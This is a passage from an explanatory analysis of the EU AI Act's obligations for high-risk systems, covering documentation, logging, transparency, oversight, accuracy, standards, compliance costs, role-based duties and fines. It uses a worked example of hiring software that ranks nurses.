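The provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The documentation is meant to show authorities and notified bodies that the system meets the requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the main design choices, the data and the test reports.

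For the hiring software, this file would contain the description of the training data, the list of risks, the results for the two age groups and the reasons for choosing particular metrics. An authority may not ask for the file until years later, when the engineers who made the decisions may have left, so a bare statement that "bias testing was satisfactory" would be of little use.

The Act allows small and medium-sized companies to provide the information on a simplified form that the Commission must create. The Digital Omnibus on AI extends this option to "small mid-caps", which are too big to count as medium-sized but are not yet large. Notified bodies must accept the form. Its value will depend on what the Commission leaves out, because hiring software from a small company can reject as many applicants as software from a large one.

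### Article 12: record-keeping

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically while it operates. These logs should make it possible to trace how the system worked and spot situations where it may present a risk, and they should support the provider's monitoring after sale. An inspector can check this requirement fairly easily by running the system and looking at what it records.

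The hard part is deciding what to record. The proposal set minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It had no such list for hiring software. Sensible logs for that software would include its version, the job vacancy, the information extracted from each application, the score, and any change the recruiter made. The version is easy to forget, but if the firm updates its model in April, a nurse whom the software rejected in March will struggle to prove anything unless someone can find out which model produced the score.

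The Act makes clear that logging must be possible over the system's whole lifetime, and adds helping deployers monitor the system to the purposes of logging. It drops the proposal's requirement that logging follow recognised standards or common specifications. Like the proposal, it has no minimum list of what hiring software must log.

### Article 13: transparency towards users

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must give the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, the oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and any changes the provider has already planned.

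A recruiter who sees a score of 73 next to a nurse's name needs to know what it means. It could mean a 73% chance that a human recruiter would approve the application, or a position relative to the other applicants. The firm could test its explanation by asking recruiters to interpret sample results. It should also warn them about cases the system handles less well, such as scanned documents or careers spent partly abroad.

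Where applicable, the Act also requires information about the system's ability to explain its output and about how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. But it requires performance results for specific groups only "when appropriate", whereas the proposal required the provider to report performance for the groups on which customers would use the system. This qualifier could determine whether the hospital in the worked example learns about the 30% miss rate. The firm makes the first judgement about what is appropriate, though it is hard to see how leaving the rate out would be appropriate for a hiring tool.

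### Article 14: human oversight

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the user to carry out, or both. Under the proposal, the measures should enable the person overseeing the system to understand its capacities and limits, notice when something is going wrong, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. This person should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

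Effective human oversight can depend on the screen layout. A recruiter who receives only the top 20 of 400 applicants can reject any of them but cannot choose the nurse ranked 21st. The software would have to show the other applications and let the recruiter reorder them easily. The recruiter also needs time to read them, which only the hospital can provide.

Laux and colleagues worry about a human who has almost no influence on the result, and that worry applies here. A firm could address it by deliberately placing some strong applicants near the bottom of the ranking and counting how often recruiters notice. Article 14 does not require this test, but the results would be better evidence of effective oversight than the existence of an "override" button.

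The proposal called for overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limits, which is unrealistic for much modern AI. The Act replaced "fully" with "properly". It also makes the oversight measures depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. For remote biometric identification, the proposal required two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The Act keeps that rule, but exempts police, migration, border and asylum authorities where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

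### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for its purpose, and must perform consistently throughout its life. In the instructions, the provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

Robustness means coping with errors and unexpected conditions. The firm should test what happens when a nurse uploads a scanned CV, uses two columns, or writes dates in an unusual format. In French, the firm can test both robustness and bias by changing only the word for nurse, which is *infirmier* for a man and *infirmière* for a woman. If the applicant's ranking changes, the firm has found a fault.

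Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to deal with feedback loops. If the hospital hires the nurses whom the software ranks highest, and the software then learns from those hires, the new data will seem to confirm the rankings that produced it.

The cybersecurity requirement covers ordinary intrusions as well as attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data or designing an input that makes the model fail. In recruitment, the attacker could be an applicant who hides keywords in white text on a white page, where the software can read them but a recruiter cannot.

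The Act adds attacks on pre-trained components and on confidentiality to the list, and requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. Since July 2026, Article 42 has stated that certain systems that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. That rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, so the amendment mainly makes it easier to find.

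### Testing "acceptable" and "appropriate"

Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", and Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy. These are two of the vaguest words in the requirements for high-risk systems, and a provider's decision to sell may depend on them.

Article 15 does not specify which accuracy metrics should be high. The software in the worked example is 90% accurate, but accuracy depends heavily on the mix of applicants. If only 5% of applicants to a popular hospital were qualified, software that rejected everyone would be 95% accurate and useless. The firm could instead truthfully declare the share of shortlisted nurses who are qualified, which is 90% for the younger group (270 of 300) and 95% for the older one (42 of 44). On that metric, the software seems to do slightly better with older nurses, even though it wrongly rejects 18 of the 60 qualified ones.

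"Acceptable" is harder, because it involves weighing people's interests against each other. Suppose that recruiters working without the software miss 20% of qualified nurses in both age groups. Among the applicants in the example, they would wrongly reject 60 younger nurses and 12 older ones, a total of 72. The software wrongly rejects 30 younger nurses and 18 older ones, a total of 48. That is 24 fewer wrongful rejections overall, but six more among older nurses.

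One provider might reasonably accept the remaining harm because fewer people suffer overall, while another might refuse to sell because that harm falls more heavily on one group. The Act narrows the choice a little, because a provider must first reduce the gap as far as is technically feasible and could hardly accept a risk of plainly unlawful discrimination. It does not specify how to weigh fewer mistakes overall against more mistakes in one group, or whether to compare the system with human recruiters, competing software or a system that makes no mistakes.

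### How standards are meant to fill the gaps

The Commission expected harmonised standards to supply much of the missing detail. A standard could specify how to measure bias, how many test cases a provider needs, or how to decide when a risk is low enough. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* confirms that a system that meets such a standard will be presumed to conform to the parts of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

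*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes the presumption of conformity as rebuttable. Authorities can still ask questions, but the burden of proof shifts in favour of the company. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal; before then, following the standard is just good practice.

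Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that this arrangement moves much of the real rule-making into private standards bodies, where technical committees may end up making choices about values. In the worked example, a committee that chose the miss rate as the measure of fairness and allowed a gap of five percentage points would be deciding how much disadvantage older nurses should bear. Its decision would appear in a technical document, and the European Parliament would have no vote on it.

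In a case before the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that standards bodies develop harmonised standards at its request and that it reviews the results before deciding whether to publish their references. A standards committee therefore cannot give its own standard legal effect. Companies may also ignore a standard and prove compliance in another way.

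Article 41 provides another safeguard by letting the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity. Under the proposal, it could do so whenever it considered the standards insufficient or saw a need to address a specific safety or fundamental rights concern. The Act allows this only if the standards bodies have refused a request, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate.

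These controls are real, but they address only part of the criticism. Reviewing a finished standard doesn't open its choices to public debate, and few small companies will give up the presumption of conformity to defend a method of their own. But Parliament could hardly have set one acceptable error rate for both hiring nurses and detecting tumours, so someone has to make these choices closer to the product. The more useful questions are who takes part and whether outsiders can follow the discussion.

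There is some encouraging evidence on participation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC and its experts contributed to the first standard from the beginning. But consumers' interests are not always those of job applicants, and ANEC's involvement does not show how much influence it had. Transparency looks weaker. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to improve it.

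### Where the standards stand

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees for general and electrotechnical products, and updated it in June 2025. The committees have since completed one standard, EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026.

The reference for the quality management standard has appeared in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, following Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The October date is the one that matters legally, which explains why some accounts say the standard was published in October, although CEN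 and CENELEC released it in July.

EN 18286 applies to every sector and covers how a provider organises its work, the subject of Article 17. ANEC adds that it also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A quality management system can ensure that the Canadian firm has a procedure for setting an error threshold and that a named manager approves it, but the firm still has to find the right threshold elsewhere.

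The standards that should help with that were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The Digital Omnibus on AI also requires the Commission to request, without undue delay, further standards that would let a manufacturer satisfy the Act and the older product-safety laws together. The missed deadlines seem to entitle the Commission to write common specifications instead. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 even if neither the standards nor the specifications are ready. In that case, the Canadian firm will have to choose its own measures of accuracy and fairness, and persuade any inspector who asks that they were good enough.

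## What "proportionate" meant

Choosing and defending those measures would cost the Canadian firm money. EU law limits the burdens that legislators may impose to achieve an aim, and the Commission said its 2021 proposal respected this limit. The Commission applied the word "proportionate" to the rules as a whole, the duties of each business in the chain, and the treatment of small companies.

### The principle in EU law

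Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, usually asks three questions:

1. Is the measure suitable for achieving a legitimate aim?
2. Is it necessary, or would something less onerous work as well?
3. Are its disadvantages out of proportion to the aim?

The court set out these steps in *Fedesa*, a 1990 judgment on an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. It also said that where legislators have wide political discretion, judges should intervene only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate". The court upheld the ban, though it accepted that the ban could cost some traders a great deal. A company that objected to the AI rules only because they were expensive would therefore have little chance of overturning them. The principle matters more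 during drafting, because the Commission has to show that it considered the burden and looked for lighter alternatives.

This test protects whoever has to follow the rules, while the human rights test that Smuha and colleagues applied to the proposal protects the job applicant. When the European Commission called its proposal proportionate, it was mostly addressing the effect on those it would regulate. It conceded that the proposal restricted the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of art and science, but argued that the restrictions were the minimum needed to prevent serious safety risks and likely violations of rights.

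### Risk, role and size

The memorandum calls the proposal proportionate mainly because it reserves the main burdens for high-risk systems. The word also describes how duties differ by role, with a full set of obligations for the provider of a high-risk system and "proportionate" ones for users, importers and distributors. The memorandum also promises measures to reduce the burden on small and medium-sized companies.

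These three ideas can conflict. A start-up with five employees may build software that ranks a million job applicants, which would justify strict rules based on risk but lenient ones based on size. A distributor may sell a very risky system but have no way to make it safer. The Commission used risk to determine whether the main rules applied and role to determine who had to do what. A company's size mainly affected how much help it would get.

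### The "best placed" rule

The principle for dividing duties by role comes from the 2020 White Paper, in which the European Commission proposed that each obligation should fall on the actor or actors best placed to address the risk. Developers may be best placed to address risks that arise during development, but they may have little control once a customer is using the system, in which case the duty should fall on the deployer. The Commission treated the question of who should compensate people for harm separately.

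The European Commission used similar reasoning in its impact assessment, the study of options and effects that accompanied the proposal, to justify giving most duties to providers. Existing laws on data protection and discrimination mainly bind the organisation that uses a system and often do not cover the company that built it. But the builder may be able to remove a problem during design, while the user may not understand the system well enough to notice it.

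The Commission also considered a different split of duties for systems that mainly threaten fundamental rights, such as hiring software. Providers would only have had to document their systems and inform customers, while users would have taken on more of the risk management. The Commission rejected this because fundamental rights law already bound users and the gap was in the rules for providers.

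The "best placed" rule is easy to apply when the actor who knows about a risk can also remove it. But suppose the French hospital makes the night-shift question on its application form optional. The Canadian firm trained its software on forms where everyone had answered, and the software treats a blank as a refusal. Nurses who skip the question rank lower, including many who would happily work nights.

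The hospital knows that the form has changed, and the firm knows how the software reads a blank, but neither knows both. Control is also divided. The hospital could restore the old form in an afternoon, but only the firm can correct the software, and it may have other customers with the same problem.

It is hard to name one actor as best placed here, and the White Paper's wording allows for several. The sensible solution is to give each a duty that matches what it knows and controls. The firm should specify what data the software needs and test what happens when some are missing. The hospital should supply suitable data, watch the results and report anything unusual. The proposal broadly took this approach. Its Article 29 made the user responsible for the relevance of input data only "to the extent the user exercises control" over them.

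Even so, the nurses are protected only if the two organisations tell each other what they know. The impact assessment noted that providers may have limited information about harm after sale, and that users cannot take proper care without information from the provider. The "best placed" rule also does not account for motives. The firm is best placed to find a fault in its model, but it may be reluctant to look for one that would be expensive to fix.

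### The options the Commission compared

The impact assessment compared four main options and a variant of the third:

| Option | What it would have meant for the hiring software |
|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | The Canadian firm could apply for a "trustworthy AI" label or ignore the scheme; the hospital would have no duties |
| 2. Separate laws for particular sectors or uses | Hiring tools might get a law of their own, perhaps with its own definition of AI |
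| 3. One law for high-risk AI | The firm and the hospital would both have binding duties |
| 3+. Option 3 with voluntary codes for other AI | The same, and the version that ranks bed-linen suppliers could follow a code |
| 4. One law for all AI | The bed-linen version would face the same duties as the hiring version |

The voluntary label was the lightest option, but careless providers were unlikely to sign up for it. Separate laws could have fitted each use more closely, and the Commission cited a proposed New York City law on automated hiring tools. But the Commission expected these laws to bring inconsistent definitions, overlapping duties and a long wait while legislators worked through one sector after another.

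Option 4 would have offered the widest protection, but it would have put low-risk software through the same procedures as high-risk software. The Commission chose option 3+ because, according to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), that option offered proportionate safeguards while keeping costs to a minimum. The Commission also considered a label for low-risk systems, but thought it might be too complex and costly for small firms and that buyers might confuse it with the CE marking.

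The risk-based approach was generally popular, but support for limiting the rules to high-risk systems was weaker. In the public consultation, 42.5% of respondents backed the limit and 30.6% had doubts about it. Among small and medium-sized companies, 51% were in favour and 21% against, while more civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it.

The legislators later disagreed with the Commission on one such point. Some respondents had asked for users to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, but the Commission considered a new duty unnecessary because most users would already have to carry out a data protection assessment under the GDPR. The Act nevertheless requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights.

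### Objections from inside the Commission

Before the Commission publishes an impact assessment, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of the draft. The Board discussed the draft for the AI Act on 16 December 2020 and rejected it. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), which reproduces both the Board's verdicts, lists three main faults. The draft did not explain how the law would fit with the planned rules on liability. It described the legal form of the options but said too little about their content. It also did not show how large the costs would be for the regulated systems, or whether fixed costs could keep small firms out of the market.

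The Board also wanted better reasons for the four prohibited practices, the list of high-risk systems and the list of obligations. All three were central to the claim that the proposal went no further than necessary.

The Commission resubmitted the assessment in February 2021 and received a positive opinion in March. The Board praised the improvements but still found that the assessment did "not clearly justify the presented cost levels" or give their sources. It asked the Commission to explain why some figures differed from those in the outside study it had relied on.

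A table attached to the opinion shows another weakness. It gives the costs to businesses in euros, but describes the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable" and the gain in trust as "not directly quantifiable". This is understandable, since nobody can reliably put a monetary value on preventing an unfair rejection. But the last step of the court's test compares advantages with disadvantages, and the Commission had figures only for the costs.

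### What the Commission expected compliance to cost

For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, the memorandum gave these estimates:

- €6,000 to €7,000 for the provider to meet the requirements
- €3,000 to €7,500 for the provider to have compliance verified
- €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the time that the user's staff spend on human oversight.

The Board's table contains the same three ranges. The provider's costs total €9,000 to €14,500, or about 5% to 9% of the system's value. For the whole EU, the Commission expected compliance to cost between €100 million and €500 million by 2025, not including verification. It assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

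The oversight figure looks modest. If an hour of a recruiter's time costs the hospital €40, the money would pay for 125 to 200 hours a year, or about three hours a week. A hospital that wanted recruiters to reread many of the rejected applications would need more.

The estimates drew on the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) describes the method. A company that met none of the requirements beforehand would spend 17% on top of its investment in a high-risk system. Most companies would spend less, because they already test their products for accuracy and keep some records. The study called this the "business-as-usual" factor. For its EU total, it assumed that 10% of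 AI systems would be high-risk.

For a system worth €170,000, 17% is about €29,000, more than four times the Commission's estimate of the cost of meeting the requirements. Business as usual may explain some of the difference. But Haataja and Bryson (2021) found in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission had also left out some of the study's cost categories, so the study and the impact assessment must be treated as separate sources.

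The most important omission was the provider's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures. CEPS and its partners estimated that building one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said including this cost would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures.

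That may be true of a medical device maker, which has long needed such procedures under other laws, but it is less obviously true of a young software company entering the hiring market. The procedures could cost that company more than the €170,000 system itself, although it could use them for later products too.

### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021, Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry US think tank.

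CEPS and its partners replied in September that Mueller had misused their figures. As far as they could tell, he had taken the 17% for companies starting from nothing and multiplied it by the highest forecast of all AI investment, although the main duties applied only to high-risk systems. If €31 billion is 17% of the investment, the total is about €182 billion. For a tenth of that total, 17% is €3.1 billion, before deducting business-as-usual costs.

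Mueller defended his estimate in an exchange with the Commission reported by Tech Monitor. He called the 10% assumption arbitrary and argued that the sectors covered by the high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. But the list covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it includes software that grades students or decides on admissions, but not software that plans the timetable. Even if 35% of AI investment went into high-risk systems, the calculation would give about €11 billion, roughly a third of the published figure.

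So the critics of the estimate are right about the headline number. Mueller had a better point about the 10%, which CEPS and its partners acknowledged was an assumption. He also argued that if established companies already had quality management systems, the law would favour them over newcomers. The Commission answered that it was funding support for new companies, thereby accepting that they might need it.

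The two sides also disagreed about what business as usual implied. Mueller asked why a law was needed if good companies already did most of what it required. The Commission replied that people's safety and fundamental rights could not depend on the goodwill of companies. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the law would cost these good companies the least, so a low average cost can hide high costs for the companies whose behaviour the law is meant to change.

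The €31 billion figure also led to a dispute about costs for small businesses. Mueller said that a small business with a single high-risk product could face costs of up to €400,000. Mueller had apparently added the highest set-up cost of a quality management system to a year's maintenance. The Commission objected that this was the maximum for an exceptional case, based on a medical device expert's estimate for a company with 100 employees. The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) calculated that quality management would cut an average small or medium-sized company's profits by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%.

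Forty per cent of a €1 million profit is €400,000, so Voss's figure fits the same maximum. It would apply only in the first year and only to a company without existing procedures. After that, maintenance would cost about 7% of profits. But the EU defines a "small" enterprise as one with turnover of up to €10 million. Many companies are far smaller, and a fixed cost would be a greater burden on them.

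None of these calculations covers all the effects of the law. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that the EU study counted only compliance costs and did not estimate whether companies would pass them on to consumers, whether small firms would suffer more, or whether people would trust AI more. Mueller's total left out the start-ups and investors that he expected the law to drive away. A later estimate from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, reported in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. This estimate is hard to compare with the 2021 figures because the Act contains duties that the proposal did not.

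### Is a fixed list really risk-based?

Risk usually means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, but Annex III lists high-risk uses without measuring either for an individual system. The list covers both software that helps a small clinic choose between six applicants for a porter's job and software that ranks every applicant to a national hospital network. Both have to meet the same requirements, although the second could do far more damage.

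A list can also leave things out. The proposal included credit scoring but not the use of AI to price life insurance, though both can depend on sensitive predictions about a person. The Act later added pricing for life and health insurance.

Companies and civil society groups still raise this problem. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with another varied group of stakeholders. Companies generally supported the risk-based approach but struggled to apply it, and several participants questioned fixed categories because many harms depend on context. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but that does not affect whether the objection is sound.

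The Commission had considered putting general criteria in the law instead of a list, and letting each provider assess its own risk. It admitted that this would be more flexible and might catch dangerous uses that the list missed, but rejected it because companies would face uncertainty and extra costs just to find out whether the rules applied to them.

Under the list, both the Canadian firm and an inspector know from the start that the software is covered. Under general criteria, the firm could argue for years that its product was not risky enough to be covered. Leaving the decision to providers would also encourage them to underestimate the risk, since they save money by concluding that a system is low-risk.

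The Commission used risk criteria to draw up the list. It started with 132 uses of AI collected by an international standards group, added others, and assessed them against ten criteria. These included how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they could opt out and whether the harm was reversible. The list therefore reflects a general judgement about the risk of each kind of use, even though some individual systems it covers may pose little risk. That judgement rested on limited evidence, and the Commission acknowledged that robust data on harm from AI were scarce.

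The Act moved partway towards the alternative. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so the Canadian firm could not use it for software that evaluates applicants. Providers who use the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council reduced the information required for registration, explicitly to make the duty more proportionate.

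### Relief for smaller companies

In 2021, the Commission decided against exempting small companies from the rules for high-risk AI. It reasoned that a small company's digital products can easily spread and affect millions of people, and that an exemption would undermine trust. It accepted that small providers would face costs similar to those of large ones.

Under the proposal, notified bodies would have to take small companies' interests into account when setting fees. Small companies would also get advice and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where a provider can test a new system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Lower fees would not help a small company selling hiring software, because no notified body has to check such software. A sandbox could help the company understand the rules, but the company would still have to follow them.

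The proposal made one adjustment to the duties themselves, in Article 17, which let a provider set up a quality management system proportionate to the size of its organisation. The Act went further in Article 63, which lets microenterprises comply with parts of that duty in a simplified way. A microenterprise must have fewer than 10 employees and meet a financial limit.

The Digital Omnibus on AI extended this option to all small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. These are companies with fewer than 250 employees that also stay within financial limits, so many more providers can now benefit. The change reduces the cost that the Commission left out of its 2021 estimate, which suggests that the critics were right to consider that cost important.

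The Omnibus gave small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees, other relief besides the simplified documentation form, including priority access to a new EU-level sandbox. The legislators argued that these companies face similar administrative difficulties to smaller ones, and that a company should not face the full burden all at once when it grows. The simplified quality management option still ends at the medium-sized limit, so a company may face extra paperwork when it hires its 250th employee.

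Some of the relief applies regardless of size. The Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development. The legislators gave the burden on smaller enterprises as one reason for relaxing the duty for everyone.

The relief for smaller companies changes how a provider organises and documents its work, but the system must meet the same requirements. If the Canadian firm has 200 employees, it may be able to keep simpler procedures than a competitor with 2,000. It still has to examine its software for bias, and its size does not make a 30% miss rate for older nurses more acceptable.

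## Who owed what: provider, importer, distributor and user

The firm has to examine its software because it is the provider, and the 2021 proposal gave the provider most of the duties. Articles 16 to 29 of the European Commission's text cover obligations, and eight of these fourteen articles deal with the provider alone. The product manufacturer, the authorised representative, the importer, the distributor and the user get one each, and Article 28 sets out when someone else becomes the provider.

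Some duties are to make the system comply, others are to check that it does, and others are to use it properly.

| Who | In the hiring example | Main duties in the proposal | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (Articles 16 to 23) | The Canadian firm | Quality management, documentation, conformity assessment, registration, logs, corrective action, reporting | Make the system comply |
| Product manufacturer (Article 24) | Nobody | The provider's duties, for AI sold with its product and under its name | Make the system comply |
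| Authorised representative (Article 25) | Nobody | Keep documents and answer authorities' requests | Help authorities check |
| Importer (Article 26) | The Irish company | Ensure that the provider has assessed and documented the system; hold back a faulty one | Check that it complies |
| Distributor (Article 27) | The reseller | Look for the marking and documents; stop sales and get faults corrected | Check that it complies |
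| User (Article 29) | The French hospital | Follow instructions, supply relevant data, monitor, keep logs, report faults | Use it properly |

### The provider

The provider must first set up a quality management system. Article 17 lists thirteen things that the written procedures must cover, including data management, testing and the handling of later changes. The last is an accountability framework, which sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. If the Canadian firm has never decided who may approve an error threshold, it has broken this rule, even if the threshold is sensible.

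The firm then writes the technical documentation and assesses its own software by checking its procedures, documentation and plan for monitoring after sale against the law or a harmonised standard. If it is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and so assumes responsibility for compliance. This makes it hard to argue later that the Irish importer should have spotted a problem.

The firm must then add the CE marking and register the system in a public EU database. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that, for most Annex III systems, the entry includes the instructions for use. A rejected nurse who knew which software the hospital used could therefore look up what the firm had told the hospital to do. The firm must also keep its documents available to inspectors for ten years after the system goes on the market.

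After the sale, the firm must still collect and analyse data on how the software performs in real use, correct faults and report serious ones. Much of this data would have to come from customers. Article 61 of the proposal required providers to analyse data "provided by users", but Article 29 did not oblige users to provide any unless something had gone wrong. A hospital that records which shortlisted nurses it hired, and how well they did, has the data the firm needs most, but could decline to share it.

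An organisation that builds a high-risk system for its own use is both provider and user. If the French hospital's IT department wrote the ranking software, the hospital would need the quality management system, the documentation and the database entry. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider this public entry important for holding employers to account, but expect some companies to fight it in court by claiming trade secrets.

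### The businesses in between

The manufacturer of a surgical robot is responsible for the AI inside it even if another firm wrote the software, as long as both are sold under the manufacturer's name. Malta objected to this rule in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper that collects comments from 17 national governments. It accepted that the manufacturer should exercise some due diligence, but wanted the main responsibilities to fall on the maker of the AI. The Commission's rule gives a hospital with a faulty robot one company to deal with, but that company may be responsible for software it cannot examine. The Act kept the rule and added duties for suppliers.

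An authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that keeps a foreign provider's documents and deals with the authorities on its behalf. The proposal required one only where there was no identifiable importer, so the Canadian firm would not have needed one. It probably would have needed one if it had sold hospitals online access to the software directly from Canada. The Act requires every non-EU provider of a high-risk system to appoint a representative, even if there is an importer. The representative must end the arrangement if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules.

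The Irish importer has to ensure that the firm has carried out the right conformity assessment and written the documentation, and that the software comes with its CE marking and instructions. It must also add its own name and address, and make sure that storage and transport do not affect compliance, a rule better suited to physical goods than to downloaded software. It does not have to test the software or repeat the bias analysis. Since the firm assesses itself, the importer is largely confirming that this self-assessment took place.

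Distributors were supposed to have a lighter duty, but Article 27 of the 2021 proposal made it heavier in one respect. Besides checking for the marking, the documents and the instructions, a distributor had to verify that the provider and the importer "have complied with the obligations set out in this Regulation". Read literally, this would require a distributor with three employees to audit the Canadian firm's bias tests, which the Commission can hardly have intended. The Act limits this check to a few specific points, such as whether the provider has a quality management system and has put its name and address on the AI system.

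### When someone finds a fault

Suppose that in April the firm releases an update that misreads Romanian nursing diplomas and treats their holders as unqualified. In June, a recruiter at the hospital notices that no Romanian nurse has reached the shortlist since the spring.

Under the proposal, the hospital had to stop using the software and inform either the firm or the reseller. It had to report the fault to an authority only if it could not reach the firm.

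If the hospital told the reseller about the fault, the reseller had to stop selling the software until it complied again. For copies already sold, the reseller had to correct the fault, withdraw or recall the software, or ensure that another business in the chain did so. In practice, it would have contacted the Canadian provider. If the fault put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the reseller also had to immediately inform the authorities in every EU country where it had sold the software.

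The importer could not place any more copies on the market until the provider had fixed the fault, and it had to tell the provider and the authorities about any risk. Article 26 did not cover copies already sold. This is odd, because Article 27 gave the distributor a duty to deal with them, even though the distributor is further from the source of the problem.

The firm had the most to do. It had to correct, withdraw or recall the software immediately and inform its distributors and importer. Article 21 did not require it to inform users, so a second hospital with the same update might have heard about the fault late or not at all. If the firm knew the fault presented a risk, it had to inform the authorities in each country where it had made the software available.

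A separate deadline applied if the malfunction breached EU law that protects fundamental rights, as discrimination against Romanian nurses probably would. The firm then had to report the malfunction as soon as it established a likely link between the software and the breach, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the malfunction. If the hospital phoned on 3 June, the firm had to report by 18 June at the latest.

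The authority could inspect the training data and, where necessary, the source code. It could order the firm to correct or recall the software, and ban the software from the national market if the firm failed to act. Article 67 also let the authority act against a system that complied with the law but still put people at risk, which was a valuable safeguard because the scheme relied so much on self-assessment.

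But the duties all concerned the product, so nobody in the chain had to tell the Romanian nurses what had happened or reconsider the applications that the software had rejected between April and June. To rely on discrimination law, the nurses would first have had to find out some other way.

The Act closes some of these gaps. The firm must also inform deployers and investigate the causes of a risk with the deployer that reported it. The hospital must inform the market surveillance authority as well as the provider or distributor. The usual deadline for reporting a serious incident is still 15 days, but it falls to ten after a death and to two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital must also tell applicants that it uses the system, so the nurses would know that software had played a part, but the Act still does not require anyone to reopen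 the rejected applications.

### The fines

Both texts set maximum fines as a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, normally whichever is higher.

| Breach | Proposal | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Data governance (Article 10) | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other obligations | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
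| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

Under the proposal, a provider with poor training data faced the same maximum fine as one that manipulated people through subliminal techniques, while a failure of human oversight fell into the tier below. One reason to treat data so seriously is that a model trained on biased hiring decisions is likely to repeat that bias for every customer. But the highest fine applied to breaches of Article 10's requirement that data be error-free and complete, which no provider could fully meet. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that a recital softened this requirement by asking only that data meet it "sufficiently". The Act moved data governance down to the ordinary tier of fines.

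For small companies, the fines changed much more than the table suggests. If the Canadian firm has an annual turnover of €20 million, 6% of that is €1.2 million. But under the proposal the higher of the two figures applied, so the firm risked a fine of up to €30 million, one and a half times its annual turnover, for a breach of Article 10. Authorities had to take a company's size into account when setting the fine, but this did not lower the maximum.

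Under the Act, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. The firm would therefore risk 3% of €20 million, or €600,000. Since July 2026, small mid-caps have had the same protection, except for prohibited practices.

The French hospital might not face a fine, because both texts let each country decide whether and to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies.

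### What the proposal asked of users

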